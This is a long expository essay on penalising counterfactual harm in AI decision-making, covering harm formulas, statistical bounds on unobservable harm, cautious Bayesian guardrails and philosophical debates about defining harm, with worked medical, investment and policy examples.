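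The choice is harder if treatment 1 isn't available. Leaving patients untreated scores 0.5, and treatment 2 scores higher only if λ is below 3. Treatment 2 saves four people for every one it kills who would have lived, and at λ = 3 the agent gives a unit of harm four times the weight of a unit of benefit, so the two options score the same. If λ is higher, the agent withholds the treatment, and 500 of every 1,000 patients die instead of 200.

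Later researchers have used the same comparison with other defaults and measures. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) compares the prediction an expert makes alone with the one the same expert would have made using a decision support system. The system can cause harm only in cases that the expert gets right alone. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) applies the max formula to an AI's internal model of the world. This gives the harm that the AI expects from a decision, which may differ from the actual harm.

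Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, penalise the harm rate, which is how often an action leaves someone worse off than a reference action would have. They illustrate it with four invented patients who each need treatment twice. Surgery both times gives a total outcome of 30, but half of the operations leave a patient worse off than medication would have. Surgery followed by medication gives 29 and reduces the number of harmful decisions from four out of eight to two. If each harmful decision subtracts β from the total, and later outcomes count as much as earlier ones, surgery followed by medication scores higher when β is above 0.5.

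A harm rate is easy to interpret, but it gives a headache the same weight as a death. Li and colleagues therefore also define a harm value, which, like the formula from Richens and colleagues, measures the size of the loss. The measures agree for the two treatments because death is the only possible loss.

For a sequence of decisions, Richens and colleagues suggest subtracting λh from the reward at every step, where h compares the step's actual result with the result of standard treatment from the same state. This is the plain stepwise baseline, so it would miss a drug's slow damage to the liver unless the reward for the day of the prescription already reflected that damage. Li and colleagues' penalty also compares outcomes only at the current step.

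### An assistant that manages an investment

A standard way to make an agent cautious is to penalise risk. Richens and colleagues show how penalising harm differs from this, using the example of an investor, Alice, who has put $80 into the stock market. Her return follows a bell curve with an average of $100 and a standard deviation of $100, so she has about a 16% chance of losing more than she put in. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by anything from 0 to 20, make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10 to her return, or cancel the investment and return her $80. The default action is to leave the investment alone.

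| | Expected return | Standard deviation | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | $100 | $100 | $0 |
| Add a certain $10 | $110 | $100 | $0 |
| Multiply by 20 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $158 |
| Cancel | $80 | $0 | $51 |

An assistant that simply maximises the expected return multiplies the investment by 20. If Alice would have lost $100, she now loses $2,000.

A risk-averse assistant subtracts a multiple of the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. With a weight of 0.004, leaving the investment alone scores 100 − 40 = 60, the certain $10 scores 110 − 40 = 70, and cancelling scores 80, so the assistant cancels. With a weight of 0.002, it prefers to multiply the investment by 2.5, which scores 125, while the certain $10 scores 90. As the weight rises past about 0.0031, the assistant switches from multiplying to cancelling. It never takes the certain $10, although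 that would leave Alice $10 richer however the market moved.

That result depends on the figures. If the certain gain were $12, a risk-averse assistant would take it at a narrow range of weights around 0.0031. Whatever the figures, though, the variance penalty treats the risk that Alice took herself the same as the risk that the assistant adds, so the assistant has a reason to take away a bet that she wanted to make.

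A harm-averse assistant compares each option with what Alice's own investment would have earned. Adding $10 to her return does no harm, because it always leaves her better off. Cancelling does harm whenever she would have earned more than $80. Multiplying her return by 20 does harm when the return would have been negative, because it makes the loss 20 times as large. The assistant never cancels if the harm weight is positive.

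However, the assistant gambles with 20 times the stake until λ reaches about 11.9, and only then chooses the certain $10. At λ = 5, for example, multiplying by 20 scores about 2,000 − 790 = 1,210, while the certain $10 scores 110. The formula adds up dollars lost, so it treats losing $2,000 as exactly 20 times as bad as losing $100, even if the larger loss would ruin Alice. A designer who cares about ruinous losses has to build that concern into Alice's utility function, because a moderate harm weight won't account for it.

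### Choosing the dose of a drug

Richens and colleagues also applied the penalty to a model fitted to clinical trials. The model comes from *Dose-response meta-analysis of differences in means* (Crippa and Orsini, 2016), which combined five trials of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole into a single curve. Across those trials, patients' symptoms improved more on the drug than on a placebo. The average advantage peaked at a dose of 19.32 mg a day, where it was 10.4 points on a 30-item symptom scale.

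Richens and colleagues turned this curve into a causal model, with a dose of zero as the default and the improvement in symptoms as the patient's utility. The best dose was 19.3 mg a day with no harm penalty and 17.3 mg at λ = 100. They also found that lowering the dose from the peak just enough to lose 0.2% of the effect cut the expected harm by half, and a 2% loss cut it by 90%. This is because the curve is nearly flat at the top, while the calculated harm rises steeply there.

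These percentages apply to a very small quantity. With the published formula and parameters, the expected harm at 19.3 mg is about 0.005 points per patient, compared with an average improvement of 10.4 points, so a 90% cut removes less than 0.005 points. Because the expected harm is so small, the weight had to be as high as 100 to move the dose by 2 mg.

Even that small figure is doubtful as a measure of harm to patients. Richens and colleagues represented variation in the drug's effect with two variances, 0.03 and 0.10, but in Crippa and Orsini these describe uncertainty about the average curve, not differences between patients. Richens and colleagues also assumed, for simplicity, that the curve's two coefficients vary independently, whereas the original analysis found a strong negative correlation between them. With that correlation included, the average effect at the best dose has a 95%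 confidence interval of 7.48 to 13.30 points, well above zero, and the calculated harm almost disappears.

The true harm could still be much larger. Within each group in the trials, patients' changes in symptoms had standard deviations of 18 to 29 points, so a drug that helps on average could still make some people worse. The trial averages can't show whether it does. The calculation also leaves out side effects, because the only utility in the model is the symptom score. Crippa and Orsini estimate that about 10.4 mg a day gives 80% of the maximum effect, and they note that a lower dose might avoid side effects. Avoiding side effects may be a better reason to lower the dose than the harm calculation, which is useful mainly for showing that the penalty can be applied to a standard statistical model.

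### Why a fixed reward can fail after a change

Richens and colleagues prove that no reward defined without counterfactuals works in every environment. Such a reward can work in particular cases. In the example above, a designer could simply give deaths after treatment 2 a lower reward than deaths after treatment 1.

An objective is called factual if it is the average of some reward J(a, x, y) that depends only on the action, the context and the outcome. A fixed penalty for each injury is factual, and so is a reward model that predicts human ratings from those three things. V is not factual, because it also depends on what would have happened under the default action.

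An action is called strictly harmful if some other action gives the person at least as much expected utility with less expected harm. Treatment 2 is strictly harmful when treatment 1 is available. An objective is strictly harmful in an environment if at least one policy that maximises it sometimes takes a strictly harmful action.

Theorem 2 states that maximising the expected value of V is never strictly harmful, whatever the utility function, environment or default action, as long as λ is above zero. The proof is that if another action gave at least as much utility with less harm, it would have a higher V, so the agent would have chosen it instead.

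Theorems 3 and 4 assume outcome dependence, which means that for any two of the actions in question, the best outcome of each is better for the person than the worst outcome of the other. This holds for most people in most situations, but it fails for a patient who would rather die treated than survive untreated.

Theorem 3 concerns an agent that maximises the person's own expected utility. If outcome dependence holds for the default action and one other action, then some change in how actions lead to outcomes makes this agent's objective strictly harmful. To prove this, Richens and colleagues construct an environment in which the two actions give equal expected utility, but some people who do badly under the other action would have done well under the default. The agent is indifferent between the two, so it may choose the harmful action even though that action gives no more expected utility.

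Theorem 4 extends this to every factual reward, provided that outcome dependence holds for the default and two other actions. Two hypothetical hospitals can illustrate the argument. In both, 50% of patients recover untreated and 80% recover on either of the two treatments. In the northern hospital, everyone who dies after treatment 1 would also have died untreated, while half of those who die after treatment 2 would have lived untreated. In the southern hospital, the effects of the two treatments are swapped.

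A factual reward gives each treatment the same average in both hospitals, because the recovery rates are the same. If the reward favours treatment 1, the agent does needless harm in the southern hospital, and if it favours treatment 2, the agent does needless harm in the northern one. If it favours neither, the agent may do needless harm in both. Retraining the agent after a move wouldn't help, because the new data would look exactly like the old.

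Richens and colleagues imagine an AI health assistant whose reward includes feedback from clinicians, who penalise it when it does worse than standard treatment. They warn that it might appear safe in testing, be released widely, and then choose needlessly harmful treatments in a changed environment.

The warning is weaker than it may sound. The theorem shows only that a harmful change exists for each factual reward, not how likely that change is or how much harm it would cause. The construction relies on actions with exactly equal expected utility, and the results cover only needless harm. If treatment 2 cured slightly more people than treatment 1, it would no longer count as strictly harmful, even though it would still kill people who would otherwise have lived.

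Theorem 4 also has an unstated exception. A reward given simply for taking the default action is factual and never strictly harmful, because the default action causes no harm compared with itself. The proof avoids this case by making the agent choose between other options. An agent that always takes the default action would be of little use, but the exception means the theorem applies only to agents with some reason to depart from the default.

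Richens and colleagues also give a numerical example. They change the dose model so that untreated patients' symptoms vary widely and the drug reduces that variation. They state that an agent that penalises variance would then choose a dose that is less effective and more harmful than the most effective one. With their published parameters, the agent instead chooses a somewhat lower dose, which is less effective but also less harmful. The theorem doesn't depend on this example, but without it, only the argument supports the claim that the danger is realistic.

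The comparison with V is also uneven, because Theorem 2 assumes that the agent has the correct causal model of whatever environment it is in. In the two hospitals, an agent with only the recovery rates couldn't compute V correctly either, because those rates don't show which treatment kills people who would otherwise have lived. It would need other knowledge, such as how the drugs work, or a cautious upper limit on the harm.

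Ordinary designers could also use such knowledge. If the hospital tested patients for the allergy and included the result in the context, an agent with a factual reward could learn not to give treatment 2 to allergic patients. Better records can remove many of the cases in which a factual reward goes wrong, although they won't reveal every counterfactual.

All four theorems take the definition of harm as given. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), by Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, proposes a rival definition under which a person suffers harm only if her utility falls below a default level. If the comparison with a default action misses some real harms, an agent that maximises V can satisfy theorem 2 and still cause those harms needlessly.

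## Estimating harm that cannot be observed directly

A hospital can record whether a treated patient recovered, but not whether the same patient would have recovered untreated. The harm formula needs both facts. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and it affects every penalty that compares what happened to a person with what would have happened otherwise.

### What a perfect trial leaves open

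In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the treatment, so the treated and untreated groups are alike in other respects. The difference in their recovery rates is therefore a fair estimate of the treatment's average effect, even though its effect on each person can't be observed. That average doesn't show how many people the treatment made worse off.

In a hypothetical trial, 50% of patients recover without treatment and 80% recover with it. Each patient belongs to one of four types, and very different mixtures of types produce the same trial results. The table gives three such mixtures for 1,000 patients.

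| | Mixture A | Mixture B | Mixture C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recover either way | 500 | 400 | 300 |
| Recover only if treated | 300 | 400 | 500 |
| Recover only if untreated (harmed by treatment) | 0 | 100 | 200 |
| Die either way | 200 | 100 | 0 |
| Total who recover untreated | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Total who recover with treatment | 800 | 800 | 800 |

Mixtures A and B match the two treatments that Richens and colleagues use to illustrate counterfactual harm. Mixture C is the worst case. Anyone the treatment harms must recover without it and die with it. Half of the patients meet the first condition but only 20% meet the second, so the treatment can harm at most 20%. If p₀ is the recovery rate without treatment and p₁ the rate with it, the general limits are

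max(0, p₀ − p₁) ≤ share harmed ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁)

The lower limit on the share harmed is above zero only when the treatment does worse on average. A larger trial would measure the 50% and the 80% more precisely, but the share harmed could still be anything from 0 to 20%.

This range is wide enough to change what an agent does. With a harm weight of 2, treating everyone scores 0.8 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.6 under mixture B and 0.8 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 under mixture C, while leaving everyone untreated scores 0.5. The agent would therefore treat under B but not under C, although both mixtures fit the same data. An agent that always assumed the worst case would withhold a treatment that saves 300 more people per 1,000, even if the treatment harmed nobody.

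### Narrowing the range with patients' characteristics

*What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) derives the narrowest range of harm estimates that a given dataset can support. The limits of this range are called sharp because every value between them is consistent with the data. The method applies the formula above within each group of people who share the same recorded characteristics, then averages the results.

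For example, the trial's patients might divide equally into two groups:

| | Recover untreated | Recover with treatment | Share harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 95% | 75% | 20% to 25% |
| Severe cases | 5% | 85% | 0% to 5% |
| All patients | 50% | 80% | 10% to 15% |

The overall recovery rates are the same as before, but the estimated share of patients harmed has narrowed from 0–20% to 10–15%. The hospital now knows that the treatment harms some people, and it can reduce that harm by treating only the severe cases. If it does, 90% of all patients recover and the treatment harms at most 2.5% of all patients.

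Knowing people's characteristics rarely removes the uncertainty completely. Kallus proves that data can determine the exact share of people harmed only if, in every group where the two policies differ, at least one of the treatments always gives the same result. For instance, if every severely ill patient died without treatment, the treatment couldn't make any of them worse off.

Kallus also applied the method to a French experiment that offered unemployed people standard benefits, counselling from a public agency or counselling from a private firm. The outcome was whether they found work within six months. Moving people from private to public counselling had a slightly positive average effect, so a policymaker might approve the change. The lower limit on the share of people harmed was zero when the analysis ignored personal characteristics, but above zero when it used them, even after allowing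 for sampling error. Some people who stayed unemployed under public counselling would therefore have found work under private counselling. The same was true of moving people from standard benefits to either kind of counselling. However, the characteristics predicted employment rather poorly and tightened the limits only somewhat.

To calculate the limits, researchers have to estimate recovery rates for each kind of person, and those estimates may be wrong. Kallus's procedure still gives valid limits under several kinds of estimation error, but they are wider than necessary. The procedure also assumes that the recorded characteristics account for who received which treatment. Randomisation guarantees this, but ordinary hospital records do not. Even a tight limit on how many people a change harms doesn't identify who they are.

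### Assuming a correlation

A reward function needs one number for harm, and a range doesn't supply it. Li and colleagues get a single number by adding an assumption. Their adjusted reward is

R(a) = Y(a) − β × HR(x; a, a′)

Y(a) is the outcome of action a, β is the penalty weight, and HR is the harm rate for people in state x, with a′ as the reference action. Designers can fix the reference action in advance or take it from an existing policy.

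The four-patient example from the previous section needs no added assumption, because it lists what each patient would experience under both surgery and medication. Real records have only one of the two outcomes. Li and colleagues fill the gap with a copula, a formula that combines two separate distributions into a joint one. The version they use assumes bell curves and gives

HR = Φ( (r′ − r) / σ ), where σ² = s² + s′² − 2ρss′

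Here r and s are the average and standard deviation of outcomes under action a, r′ and s′ are the same quantities under the reference action, and Φ converts its argument into a probability using the standard bell curve. Researchers can estimate r, s, r′ and s′ from data, but not ρ, the correlation between a person's outcomes under the two actions. If ρ is 1, people rank in the same order under both actions, so whoever does best on medication would also do best after surgery. If ρ is 0, a person's outcome under one action does not help predict their outcome under the other.

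The choice of ρ can greatly change the estimated harm rate. Suppose surgery averages 6 points and medication 5, each with a standard deviation of 2. Surgery's harm rate is then 36% if ρ is 0, 31% if it is 0.5, 13% if it is 0.9, and zero if it is 1. No amount of data on who had which treatment and how they fared can show which figure is right. Li and colleagues therefore recommend trying a range of plausible values of ρ.

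The algorithm has two stages. The first estimates the averages and standard deviations from past records, computes a harm rate for every recorded decision, and subtracts β times that rate from the recorded outcome. The second runs fitted Q-iteration, a standard method for learning a policy from old records. It estimates the long-run value of each action in each state as the adjusted outcome plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, and repeats this until the values of earlier decisions account for later rewards. The policy then picks the action with the highest value.

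Li and colleagues prove that with enough data the learned policy comes close to the best possible one in both adjusted reward and harm. The proofs assume that the estimated harm rates are close to the true ones, so they do not cover cases where ρ is wrong.

### Results in simulation and on HIV records

The simulations followed 1,000 artificial patients over 20 steps, with 100 repetitions. In the simpler of two settings, a policy trained without the penalty had an outcome of 2.304 and average harm of 0.126. A small penalty, β = 0.1, cut harm to 0.070 and lowered the outcome only slightly, to 2.264. At β = 0.5, harm was 0.043 and the outcome 1.712. Raising β to 0.9 removed no further harm but reduced the outcome to 0.981, well below the 1.548 from choosing treatments at random. (The paper labels its main comparison in this setting β = 0.5, but the figures match those for β = 0.1.) In the more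 complex setting, β = 0.9 cut harm from 0.096 to 0.035 and the outcome from 3.780 to 3.380.

These simulations were an easy test of the assumption. Li and colleagues set ρ to 1, which was the correct value because the equations that generate the outcomes apply the same chance factor whichever action the agent takes. In the simpler setting, treatment lowers the immediate outcome exactly when the patient's recorded state is above zero, so the algorithm could identify these patients from the record alone.

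The second test used 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, each with 60 monthly measurements, and four drug combinations, one of which served as the reference action. The ranges in the table cover results for ρ = 0, 0.5 and 1.

| Policy | Estimated outcome | Estimated harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment in the records | 3.345 | 0.383 |
| Learned without a penalty | 6.063 | 0.268 |
| Penalty, β = 3 | 5.317 to 5.701 | 0.122 to 0.130 |
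| Penalty, β = 5 | 5.085 to 5.246 | 0.081 to 0.113 |
| Penalty, β = 7 | 4.901 to 5.095 | 0.065 to 0.077 |

The penalty cut the estimated harm rate by more than half at every setting and reduced the outcome by 6% to 19%. But Li and colleagues estimated the harm in this table instead of observing it, and they used the same formula for the estimate and the penalty. The results therefore show that the algorithm lowers the estimate it was designed to lower. The check on ρ is also incomplete. Under the formula, a fixed policy's harm rate should change with ρ, but the paper gives 0.268 for the unpenalised policy and 0.383 for the recorded treatment at all three values of ρ.

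### Whether unobservable harm should guide decisions

Some statisticians think trying to estimate unobservable harm is a mistake, because a good decision doesn't depend on what would have happened to the same patient under another treatment.

Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl (2023) take the opposite view in *Personalized decision making*, showing that a trial combined with records of what people choose for themselves can reveal more about individuals than the trial alone. In their invented example, 21% of trial patients of each sex survive without a drug and 49% survive with it. Outside the trial, 70% of each sex choose the drug. Among these men, 70% survive whether or not they take it. Among the women, 27% of those who take it survive, compared with 70% of those who decline it.

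Men who decline the drug and survive make up 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% of all men. The trial shows that only 21% of men can survive without the drug, so none of the men who take it would have lived without it. Men who take it and survive make up 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, which is everyone who can survive on the drug, so every man who declines it would have died had he taken it. Giving the drug to all men would therefore save 49% of them and kill 21% who would otherwise have lived. The same reasoning for women shows that the drug saves 28% and kills practically none. Mueller and Pearl conclude that men and women face different decisions, although the trial alone doesn't distinguish them.

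Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn (2023) reject this approach as dangerous in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*. They defend ordinary decision theory, in which a doctor compares the likely outcomes of each treatment for similar patients and chooses the treatment with the better prospects. A man who knows only the trial results has a 49% chance of surviving with the drug and 21% without it, so he should take it. He will experience only one of the two outcomes, and how they would have been paired does not affect his chances.

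*Perspective on "Harm" in Personalized Medicine* (Aaron Sarvet and Mats Stensrud, 2023) distinguishes two meanings of harm. In the counterfactual sense, a treatment harms a patient who would have done better without it. In what the paper calls the interventionist sense, a treatment harms a group of patients with certain characteristics if they do worse on average with it than without it. A trial can directly test for interventionist harm but not for counterfactual harm, and choosing either definition has ethical as well as statistical consequences.

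Mueller and Pearl's example is less of a problem for their critics than it first appears, because a doctor could ask each man whether he would choose the drug. Men who would decline it have a 70% chance of surviving without it and none with it, so ordinary decision theory is already enough to rule out treating them. If the doctor treats only the men who want the drug, 70% of all men survive instead of 49%. The records are valuable here because they point to a characteristic worth asking about, which the doctor can use without counterfactuals.

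The disagreement remains when no such characteristic is available and two treatments have the same recovery rate, as in the example from Richens and colleagues. Dawid and Senn's approach then gives no reason to prefer the less harmful treatment. Choosing that treatment does not reduce expected recoveries, so the counterfactual comparison works well as a tie-breaker. The comparison is harder to defend when the agent gives up expected recoveries to lower a harm rate that depends on a guessed correlation.

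### Inferring what an agent believes about harm

An outside observer faces a similar problem when estimating how much harm an AI system expects its decisions to cause. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* treats the system as if it chose actions by consulting an internal causal model, and assumes that this model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the training environment. The observer sees the decisions and their results but not the model.

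Many internal models fit the same behaviour, so the observer can only establish a range for the harm the system expects. For a yes-or-no outcome such as recovery, the reasoning used for the trial gives this range. A system that correctly predicts recovery rates of 50% without treatment and 80% with it may have an internal model in which treatment harms anywhere from 0% to 20% of patients. The formula printed in the paper gives 30% to 50% for this case, which doesn't fit the paper's definition of harm because it is the range for the share of patients who recover with or without treatment.

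Behaviour reveals even less about how a system will act once conditions change. In one of the paper's examples, a medical AI learns the effects of two treatments, and patients then start taking a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a new level. Two internal models fit the training data equally well, but one predicts success rates of 80% for the first treatment and 20% for the second, while the other predicts 40% and 80%. An observer therefore can't tell which treatment the AI will choose. If the AI knows only that something about the patients has changed, and not how, the paper proves that its past behaviour doesn't rule out any decision.

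These results count against relying on behavioural tests alone to check a harm penalty. A system may pass every test because it can identify which patients a treatment harms, or because the test cases never required it to.

### Acting on a cautious theory

When several theories fit the evidence, designers can make an agent estimate harm using one of the more pessimistic ones. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) explain the idea in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* with a committee whose members hold different theories of the world. One member is right, but nobody knows which. The true risk therefore can't be greater than the highest estimate of harm that any member gives. But if the agent always used that estimate, a single far-fetched theory could block every action, so the method also accounts for how plausible each theory is.

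For each theory, the method multiplies its probability, given the data so far, by the probability of harm it predicts for the proposed action. It then selects the theory with the largest product and uses that theory's prediction as the estimated upper limit on the risk. A guardrail blocks the action if the limit is too high. An invented case with three theories shows the effect:

| | Probability of the theory | Predicted harm | Product |
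|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | 70% | 1% | 0.7% |
| Theory 2 | 25% | 10% | 2.5% |
| Theory 3 | 5% | 90% | 4.5% |

The products add up to an average risk of 7.7%, so a guardrail set at 10% would allow the action. The cautious method selects theory 3, which gives a risk of 90%, and blocks the action. If later evidence reduced theory 3 to 1% and left theory 2 at 15%, the method would select theory 2, which gives a risk of 10%.

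Bengio and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the reported limit is at least as high as the true theory's prediction. The proof assumes that the true theory is among the candidates and starts with a probability above zero, and that the observations are independent draws from one source. Their basic result doesn't specify how much data is enough, so the method might drop theory 3 too early even if it is true. An agent that learns as it acts doesn't get independent observations. For that case, they derive separate bounds that hold only with a certain probability.

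The method leaves the definition of harm open and requires only that harm either happens or doesn't. Counterfactual harm can fit that description, but it can break another assumption behind the guarantee, that no two theories predict exactly the same observations. In the trial with recovery rates of 50% and 80%, treatment might harm 5% of patients under one theory and 20% under another. Both theories predict the same results, so further trials of the same kind would never change their relative probabilities. If the designers initially gave the first theory a probability of 90% and the second 10%, multiplying each theory's probability by its harm rate would always give 4.5% and 2%. The method would therefore keep reporting the first theory's rate of 5%, even if the true rate were 20%. It suits harms that appear in the data, such as deaths. For counterfactual harm, a safe upper limit has to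 be the highest rate among all the theories that the data can't distinguish, which is 20% in this trial.

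## Cases the comparison gets wrong, and rival definitions

Even if an agent knew exactly what would have happened under the default action and didn't have to estimate it, its penalty would still miss some obvious harms, because a person can be clearly injured without being worse off than she would otherwise have been.

### When something else would have struck anyway

In a case of preemption, one cause produces a bad outcome just before another would have produced it. In an example from Ben Bradley's *Doing Away with Harm* (2012), Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so the heart attack leaves him no worse off, and the counterfactual comparative account implies that it didn't harm him.

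A penalty built on the account has the same gap. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* describes a military drone that has to decide whether to bomb a camp. A refugee camp is close to a camp of rebels who are about to kill all the refugees. The drone bombs the refugees by mistake. If holding fire is the default action, the harm penalty is zero, because the rebels would have killed the same people.

In the factory town, suppose a rival company would build an identical cheap plant if the agent didn't. The measured harm from the agent's plant then falls from 20 illnesses to zero, so the agent builds it however heavily harm is weighted. If the rival also leaves the decision to such an agent, whichever agent builds first escapes the penalty, and 20 people fall ill.

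Hanna defends the account by separating overall harm from pro tanto harm, which is harm in some respect. Unruh, in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, gives the example of a footballer who twists her ankle while scoring an important goal. The injury harms her in one respect, however much she benefits from the goal. The heart attack could likewise harm Batman in one respect without making him worse off overall. This distinction may rescue the definition, but a penalty on overall harm would still be zero in this case, so the designer would need a separate measure of harm in a single respect.

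### Withholding a gift

Bradley's other main objection concerns failures to benefit. Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, then decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed him, although most people would say that Batman merely failed to benefit him.

Richens and colleagues deal with this by measuring harm against the default action. If the default is to give nothing, keeping the clubs does no harm. If a customer has already paid for the clubs, the default is to hand them over, and a shop assistant who withholds them does harm equal to what the clubs were worth to the customer.

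When the default follows custom, ending a customary gift can also count as harm. Suppose an agent distributes a charity's money, and its default is last year's plan, which gives one village a grant worth 10 to the people there. The same money would be worth 30 in a poorer village. Keeping the plan scores 10 and moving the grant scores 30 − 10λ, so the agent keeps the plan if λ is above 2. If the default is no grants, neither choice does harm and the agent always moves the money.

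Some defenders of the comparative account accept that Batman may have harmed Robin. In one version of the story, the Joker talks Batman out of the gift. Hanna argues that the Joker harms Robin a little by depriving him of a benefit, and that he does so only by changing Batman's mind. Batman's change of mind has the same effect on Robin, so if the Joker's act is harmful, Batman's is too. Justin Klocksiem, who wrote *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm*, thinks the answer depends on how close Robin came to getting the clubs. If Batman's intention was shaky, Robin would probably have gone without them anyway.

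Hanna adds that calling something a harm doesn't settle how much it matters morally. Batman may have only a weak reason not to harm Robin in this way. A harm penalty can't reflect that difference, because it multiplies every unit of harm by the same λ. The agent receives the same penalty for a lost gift worth 1 unit as for an injury worth 1 unit.

### A person who would not otherwise exist

The philosopher Derek Parfit made the non-identity problem famous. It arises when the act that causes someone's bad condition also causes that person to exist.

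Suppose a fertility clinic uses an AI system to advise couples on when to conceive. If one couple conceives now, the mother's infection will give the child a painful lifelong condition, and the child's lifetime well-being will be 60. If they wait until she recovers, they will have a different child, whose lifetime well-being will be 90. The default action is to wait.

Calculating the harm of conceiving now requires a value for the first child's utility in a world where that child never exists. If the designer leaves such people out of the sum, or gives non-existence a value of 0, the harm is zero. An agent that earns its reward from quick pregnancies would then advise the couple not to wait, however large λ was. Waiting would score higher under an objective that added up the well-being of whoever was born, but that score would not imply that conceiving now harms anyone.

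One response is to drop the comparison and call the painful condition a harm in itself. Gardner (2014) thinks that such non-comparative accounts are inadequate but that harm can still explain what is wrong in these cases. Like some other philosophers, Gardner first asks whether the act caused the condition and then whether the condition is bad for the person. In the clinic case, the relevant comparison might be with the same child without the condition. If that child's well-being would also have been 90, conceiving now does 30 units of harm.

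### Bradley's case for dropping the concept

Bradley proposes seven demands on a theory of harm, which Rabenberg sets out. A theory should:

- agree with clear cases
- work with any view of what makes a life go well
- apply to beings other than healthy adult humans
- not assume that harming is wrong
- identify what all harms have in common
- make harm worth caring about when people plan for their own good
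- make harm the kind of thing that moral rules could forbid

Bradley grants that the comparative account has many virtues but thinks it fails because it gives the wrong answer in clear cases of preemption and failure to benefit. No rival has won much support. Bradley concludes that harm is "a Frankensteinian jumble" and that philosophers should replace it with better-behaved notions.

Rabenberg accepts the first five demands as guidelines, and worries that the last two could rule out minor harms. Hanna disputes the counterexamples and suspects that people are quicker to call an act harmful when they already think it wrong. Other philosophers disagree about whether harm is a fixed property of an act. Norcross, in *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance* (2025), defends contextualism, the view that whether it is true to call an act harmful depends on the context of the conversation. Eggleston,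 in *Some Acts Really Harm*, objects that a speaker could then truthfully call an act harmful one day and truthfully deny it the next. Richens and colleagues are closer to Norcross, since their formula gives no result until someone supplies a default.

Designers can follow Bradley's advice more easily than moral philosophers can. Designers could define h as a loss relative to the default, stop calling it harm, and judge the definition by how agents behave under it. But then they could no longer justify the penalty by citing "first, do no harm", which uses "harm" in its ordinary sense.

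### Setbacks, bad states and causes

Joel Feinberg defined harm as a setback to a person's interests. These include welfare interests, such as health, a minimal income and freedom from coercion, and ulterior interests, a person's larger aims, such as writing a good novel or raising a family. A penalty limited to welfare interests would ignore Robin's golf clubs. But identifying a setback still requires comparing the person's situation with a baseline.

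One possible baseline is how the person was doing before the event. *What it means for an event to harm* defends an account of this type, which also requires that the event cause the person to be worse off. Batman was alive before the heart attack, so on this account the heart attack harmed him, whatever the cannonball would have done. This historical baseline has more trouble with a thief who intercepts a cheque in the post, because the person who was expecting the cheque is as rich as before.

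Seana Shiffrin rejects both kinds of comparison and defines harm as a condition that clashes seriously with a person's will. In one example, a rescuer breaks a drowning woman's arm while pulling her from a river. On this view, the rescue harms her even though it leaves her far better off. The definition is meant to explain why avoiding harm seems more urgent than providing benefits of the same size.

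Rabenberg objects that mice can suffer harm although they probably have no will, and that a child ordered out of the mud suffers none although the order clashes with her will. A broader version counts any bad state as a harm, with "bad" meaning below some acceptable level. Rabenberg replies that a billionaire who loses $1,000 suffers a small harm while remaining extremely well off. (Shiffrin denies that this is a harm.)

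A broad version would also make a poor penalty. Suppose a patient's health is 10 units below the acceptable level and a doctor can raise it to 5 below. If the reward function penalises any bad state the agent produces, the penalty is 5λ for treating the patient and zero for walking away. Elizabeth Harman, who defends a view of this kind, replies that such a doctor has prevented a worse state rather than caused a bad one. Rabenberg offers the counterexample of a wizard who gives an amputee a new arm that aches. The wizard plainly caused the aching arm but did no harm.

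On causal accounts generally, an event harms a person when it causes a state that is bad for them. The accounts differ over what makes the state bad. *A Simple Analysis of Harm* concludes that probably neither the comparative nor the causal account is true, given the counterexamples to each.

Immerman's *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account* makes the proposal closest to a null-action penalty. On this account, an act harms a person if it leaves her worse off than she would have been had the agent left her alone. An attack therefore still counts as harm when the attacker would otherwise have done something worse. If the Joker sprays tear gas in one of Batman's eyes, and would otherwise have sprayed both, Batman is still worse off than if the Joker had left him alone. The account wouldn't help with the rival factory, because the plant would go up even if the agent did nothing.

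Risberg and Johansson (2025) argue in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm* that the account fails when someone does several things at once. Suppose a man takes $10 from Bob with one hand while giving him $6 with the other. Bob ends up $4 worse off than if the man had done nothing, so the gift seems to count as a harm along with the theft. A penalty that scored the two acts together would avoid that result, but it would let an agent steal without penalty as long as it gave back as much as it took.

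### A default level and a contrast

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* complains that causal accounts never define "cause", and supplies a definition using structural causal models. An act harms a person if it meets two conditions:

- H1: the person's utility in the actual outcome is below a default utility, d.
- H2: for some alternative act, doing this act rather than the alternative caused this outcome rather than a better one.

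The default utility is a level of well-being that can be set without specifying an action that would have produced it, whereas Richens and colleagues use a default action. In the golf clubs case, d is the utility of having no clubs, so H1 fails and Batman does no harm. If Robin were Batman's caddy and received new clubs every season, d would be higher and Batman would harm him by keeping them. Withholding a tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a country where nobody expects one.

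H2 uses contrastive causation. To test it, the modeller replaces the act with the alternative while holding some other facts fixed as they actually were. If the outcome improves for at least one choice of facts, the condition is met. Holding nothing fixed gives the ordinary but-for test. In Bradley's case, the cannonball did not kill Batman, since he was already dead. If the modeller holds that fact fixed and removes the heart attack, Batman lives. The heart attack therefore caused his death, and if the default is being alive, it harmed him.

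An outcome below the default counts as harm only if an available act would have led to a better one. For example, some operations can give only temporary relief from a disease. The patient remains below the default of good health, but the surgeon causes no harm because no available act would have done better.

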